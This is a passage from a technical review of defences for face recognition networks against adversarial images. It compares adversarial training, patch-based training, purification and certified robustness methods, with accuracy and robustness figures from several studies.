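| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 1.86 | 2.02 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training, standard | 91.3% | 2.06 | 2.14 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
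| Adversarial training, TRADES | 91.0% | 2.38 | 2.51 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training, SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 1.43 | 1.93 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial training, AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 2.00 | 2.41 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial training, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 1.96 | 2.16 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 1.86 | 2.35 | 9.9 | 11.4 |

TRADES is a variant that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and altered images.

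Adversarial training made both dodging and impersonation much harder. With the ArcFace loss, the 20-step attack needed almost six times as large a change for dodging and nine times as large for impersonation. A looser or stricter threshold would have made one attack harder and the other easier, so the threshold alone can't explain the gains. The attacks used the defended networks' own gradients, as an attacker who knew about the training would.

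The gains were smaller against C&W, at 2.3 times for dodging and 3.8 times for impersonation. Training had limited how much each pixel value could change, while C&W can change a few values much more if it barely changes the others.

The ArcFace model's error rate on LFW rose from 0.3% to 12.3%, or from about 18 wrong pairs out of 6,000 to about 738. If false matches and false non-matches were equally common, about 69% of people would match at least one of nine ordinary faces at that threshold, so an impostor could get in without altering an image.

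Random resizing and padding resisted C&W about as well as some adversarially trained models, with almost no loss of accuracy. But this result may overstate its robustness, because the attacks that Yang and colleagues list don't average the gradient over many random versions of the image, as an attacker who knew about the defence could. A defence's measured benefit can also depend heavily on the attack. JPEG compression increased the change that the 20-step attack needed, but C&W succeeded against it with changes no larger than those that fooled undefended models.

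### A small loss of accuracy at a strict threshold

Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, reported a much smaller loss of accuracy. They trained FaceNet on CASIA-WebFace with and without adversarial training, and accuracy on LFW was 98.27% with it and 99.13% without. During training, they searched for adversarial alterations with a single gradient step, which finds weaker alterations than nine steps do. The smaller loss may therefore have come with less protection, but they didn't measure protection for this network.

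Even this loss doubles the number of errors, from about 52 to 104 pairs out of 6,000, and strict thresholds magnify it. Suppose that the similarity scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. If $A$ is the accuracy at the threshold midway between them, then

$$\text{FNMR} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FMR}) - 2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to four measured accuracies.

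| Model | LFW accuracy | FNMR at an FMR of 0.001 | FNMR at an FMR of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, ordinary training | 99.13% | 5% | 31% |
| FaceNet, single-step adversarial training | 98.27% | 13% | 52% |
| IResNet50, standard adversarial training | 91.3% | 64% | 94% |
| IResNet50, adversarial training with ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 78% | 97% |

These figures are only rough, because real scores don't follow bell curves this neatly and some LFW errors come from wrong labels. They suggest that a loss of less than one percentage point on LFW could mean turning away an extra 8% of genuine users at an FMR of 0.001.

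Deb and colleagues found that, at that FMR, ArcFace accepted 99.82% of genuine LFW pairs without a defence and 96.42% with adversarial training. Its FNMR therefore rose about twentyfold, from 0.18% to 3.58%. Three other methods of making the network itself robust gave FNMRs of 3.1%, 8.7% and 12.4%.

The retrained ArcFace also did worse under attack, recognising an average of 11% of altered faces across six dodging attacks, compared with 34% for the undefended model. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results, but two differences may help to explain it. Yang and colleagues' thresholds give a high FMR when a model makes many errors. At a stricter threshold, if a network's scores for genuine pairs have already fallen, a dodging attacker doesn't have to lower them as much to prevent a match. Deb and colleagues' attacks also included warped faces and changed features, which training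 on pixel noise doesn't cover.

### Why the cost may be larger for faces

A network that distinguishes sharks from teapots can rely on outlines, and changing each pixel by eight levels barely affects those. But two people of the same age and sex may differ mainly in the exact shape of an eyelid or the width of a nose. If an attacker can imitate or erase such details, a robust network has to rely on them less, which leaves it with less information for telling similar people apart.

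A large number of identities makes robust training harder. An altered image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, has to stay closer to its own category than to nine others, while one in CASIA-WebFace has to stay closer to its own identity's centre than to 10,574 others. An angular-margin loss also requires it to be closer by a set margin. This may be why Yang and colleagues' models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy with margin losses, while standard adversarial training, apparently with a plain classification loss, reached 91.3%, about 8 points below the undefended version.

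Other face classifiers show a similar loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares networks with and without adversarial training. The training used a ten-step search and limited changes to each pixel to about eight levels. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.3% on FaceScrub and from 91.2% to 83.4% on CelebA, so the error rate roughly doubled on both. These networks choose from a fixed list of people, so they don't need the strict thresholds that most deployed systems do.

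None of these comparisons tests faces and objects in the same experiment. A fair test would use the same architecture, perturbation limit, number of classes and number of images for both.

### Defences against stickers, masks and edited faces

Limits on pixel changes don't describe attacks in which someone wears a printed pattern. DOA, a defence designed for such attacks, changes how training searches for adversarial examples. It finds a rectangle of the face that hurts recognition when covered, fills it with an adversarial pattern and trains the network on the result. According to Tong and colleagues, earlier work found that DOA improved one VGG-based system's robustness to adversarial glasses by 80%.

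Tong and colleagues retrained their five closed-set systems with DOA and attacked them with glasses, stickers and face masks. The retrained VGGFace recognised more than 70% of people wearing the glasses or stickers. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against glasses and stickers. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other four systems, including VGGFace.

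The failure may be partly due to the pattern on the masks. They have a coarse grid of coloured squares over the lower face, while DOA trains on fine patterns inside a rectangle. But this difference doesn't explain why FaceNet showed the opposite result, so the defence evidently also depends on the architecture.

Shapira and colleagues' own defence, StyleAT, trains on faces edited with an image generator. Running their full 30-step attack on every photograph would take too long, so they used three steps, then added two steps of pixel noise. They also kept a third loss for unaltered faces. The table shows the share of same-person LFW pairs that a ResNet recognised when the attacker had full access to the network and knew about the defence.

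| Training | No attack | BoundStyle, second-largest edits | BoundStyle, largest edits | DiffPrivate, largest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| DOA | 99.1% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 47.2% |

StyleAT improved resistance to DiffPrivate, an attack not used in its training. But on VGG-Face, it raised recognition by less than one percentage point at the largest edits of both attacks. Adding pixel noise to the training raised or lowered robustness to BoundStyle by only about one point, so resistance to noise didn't carry over to visible edits.

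The defence does not appear to reduce accuracy, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. The ResNet missed one of the 372 unaltered pairs from the two datasets, so a true FNMR of 1.5% is still plausible. The threshold also gave an FMR of 0.01, which is much higher than a payment service or border gate would use. StyleAT may still reduce accuracy less than Yang and colleagues' training, because it starts from an already trained network and includes unaltered faces in the loss function.

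### Cleaning the image before recognition

A developer can also leave the recognition network unchanged and try to remove the attack from the image. Deb and colleagues trained a detector to flag altered faces and a purifier network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Only flagged images go through the purifier, and the detector wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs, so ArcFace still accepted 99.81% of genuine pairs, almost as many as before. Under the six attacks, recognition rose from 34% to 77%. Five other purifiers accepted between 93.7% and 97.5% of unaltered genuine pairs, possibly because they also changed real faces.

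These attacks targeted ArcFace and were not designed to fool the detector or purifier. Shapira and colleagues' results show that a defence can help much less when the attacker targets it directly. With DiffPrivate's largest edits, their defended RepVGG network recognised 88.9% of LFW pairs when the attacker had built the edits on the undefended network, but only 50.0% when the attacker had used the defended one. The undefended network recognised 38.0%, so the defence gained 51 points against an attacker who didn't know about it and 12 against one who did.

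Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The purifier gradually adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then reverses the process to recover a clean face (*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, 2025). *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard version for images.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tests a version of purification that needs only one denoising step. Without purification, impersonation attacks with a limit of about four levels succeeded against ArcFace on all 1,000 faces. With it, 86.8% of the attacks failed. But the test counted a defence as successful if the image no longer matched the intended victim, whether or not it still matched the person it showed. A blank image would therefore probably have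 scored very well, and heavy blurring alone stopped 51.4% of attacks on FaceNet.

Attackers can also design their changes to survive purification. *TAIGen* (2025) cites an attack called DiffAttack that breaks diffusion purifiers by disrupting how they reconstruct the image. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) concludes that diffusion defences for face authentication fail against attackers who adapt to them. DiffPure can also fail against attackers who know nothing about it. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, it improved recognition by up to 36.6 points against the DiffPrivate attack but lowered it by up to 6 points against the BoundStyle attack, whose changes aren't noise.

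### Mathematical guarantees

A certified defence aims to prove that no change to an image below a certain size can succeed, whatever the attacker knows. One approach limits the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the distance between two embeddings can change per unit of change to the image. This works because, if the distance is $g$ away from the match threshold, no change smaller than $g/L$ can succeed.

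*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, explains that multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives a valid $L$, but it is usually so large that the guarantee is useless. Developers therefore must build networks with a small $L$ from the start. *LipSim* (2023) does this for a model that judges how similar two images look. It proves that with $L = 1$ and embeddings of length one, the distance between two embeddings can't change by more than the overall size of the perturbation.

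For faces, that guarantee would still be small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 112 by 112 colour image by one level out of 255 has an overall size of 0.76. With $L = 1$ and a pair 0.3 away from the threshold, the guarantee covers an average change of only 0.4 levels per value.

Randomised smoothing works with an existing network. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) and *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) average the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image, which limits how fast the average can change. For embeddings of length one and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is

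$$L \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} .$$

Even with strong noise of 64 levels, the guarantee for a pair 0.3 from the threshold would be only about 0.12 levels. More noise would extend the guarantee but hide more of the face. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results suggesting an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

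*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies smoothing to face recognition models and reports "remarkably low" certified accuracy for edits that should preserve a person's identity. The paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool these models, but low certified accuracy only shows that the method could not rule such attacks out.

A robustness guarantee also covers only the kind of change assumed in its proof. Kim and colleagues found that their attack, which generates an entirely new face, fooled a certified model from Paik's group. Two of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained models resisted the attack, possibly because their embeddings differ too much from those of the attacker's local model for the attack to transfer.

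### More data and more computation

Robust learning may need far more examples, so adversarial training on a larger dataset might lose less accuracy. The best evidence on scaling comes from CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses 238 training runs to predict robustness from model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. With a better balance of these three, training matched the previous best robustness using 20% less computation. But by the same predictions, current methods would need thousands of years of supercomputer time to reach human-level robustness.

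Adversarial training for faces has used much smaller sets than the best ordinary training. Yang and colleagues used the half a million photographs in CASIA-WebFace, as did Deb and colleagues for FaceNet. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on only 52,269 pairs, and the fine-tuning still took four days on eight graphics processors for each network, plus about nine processor-days of preparation. On the cleaned WebFace set, with 42 million photographs, one pass of adversarial training with a nine-step search would take as much computation as ordinary training on about 420 million. Until someone tries this, we can't tell how much of the accuracy loss comes from small training sets and how much would remain with any amount of data.
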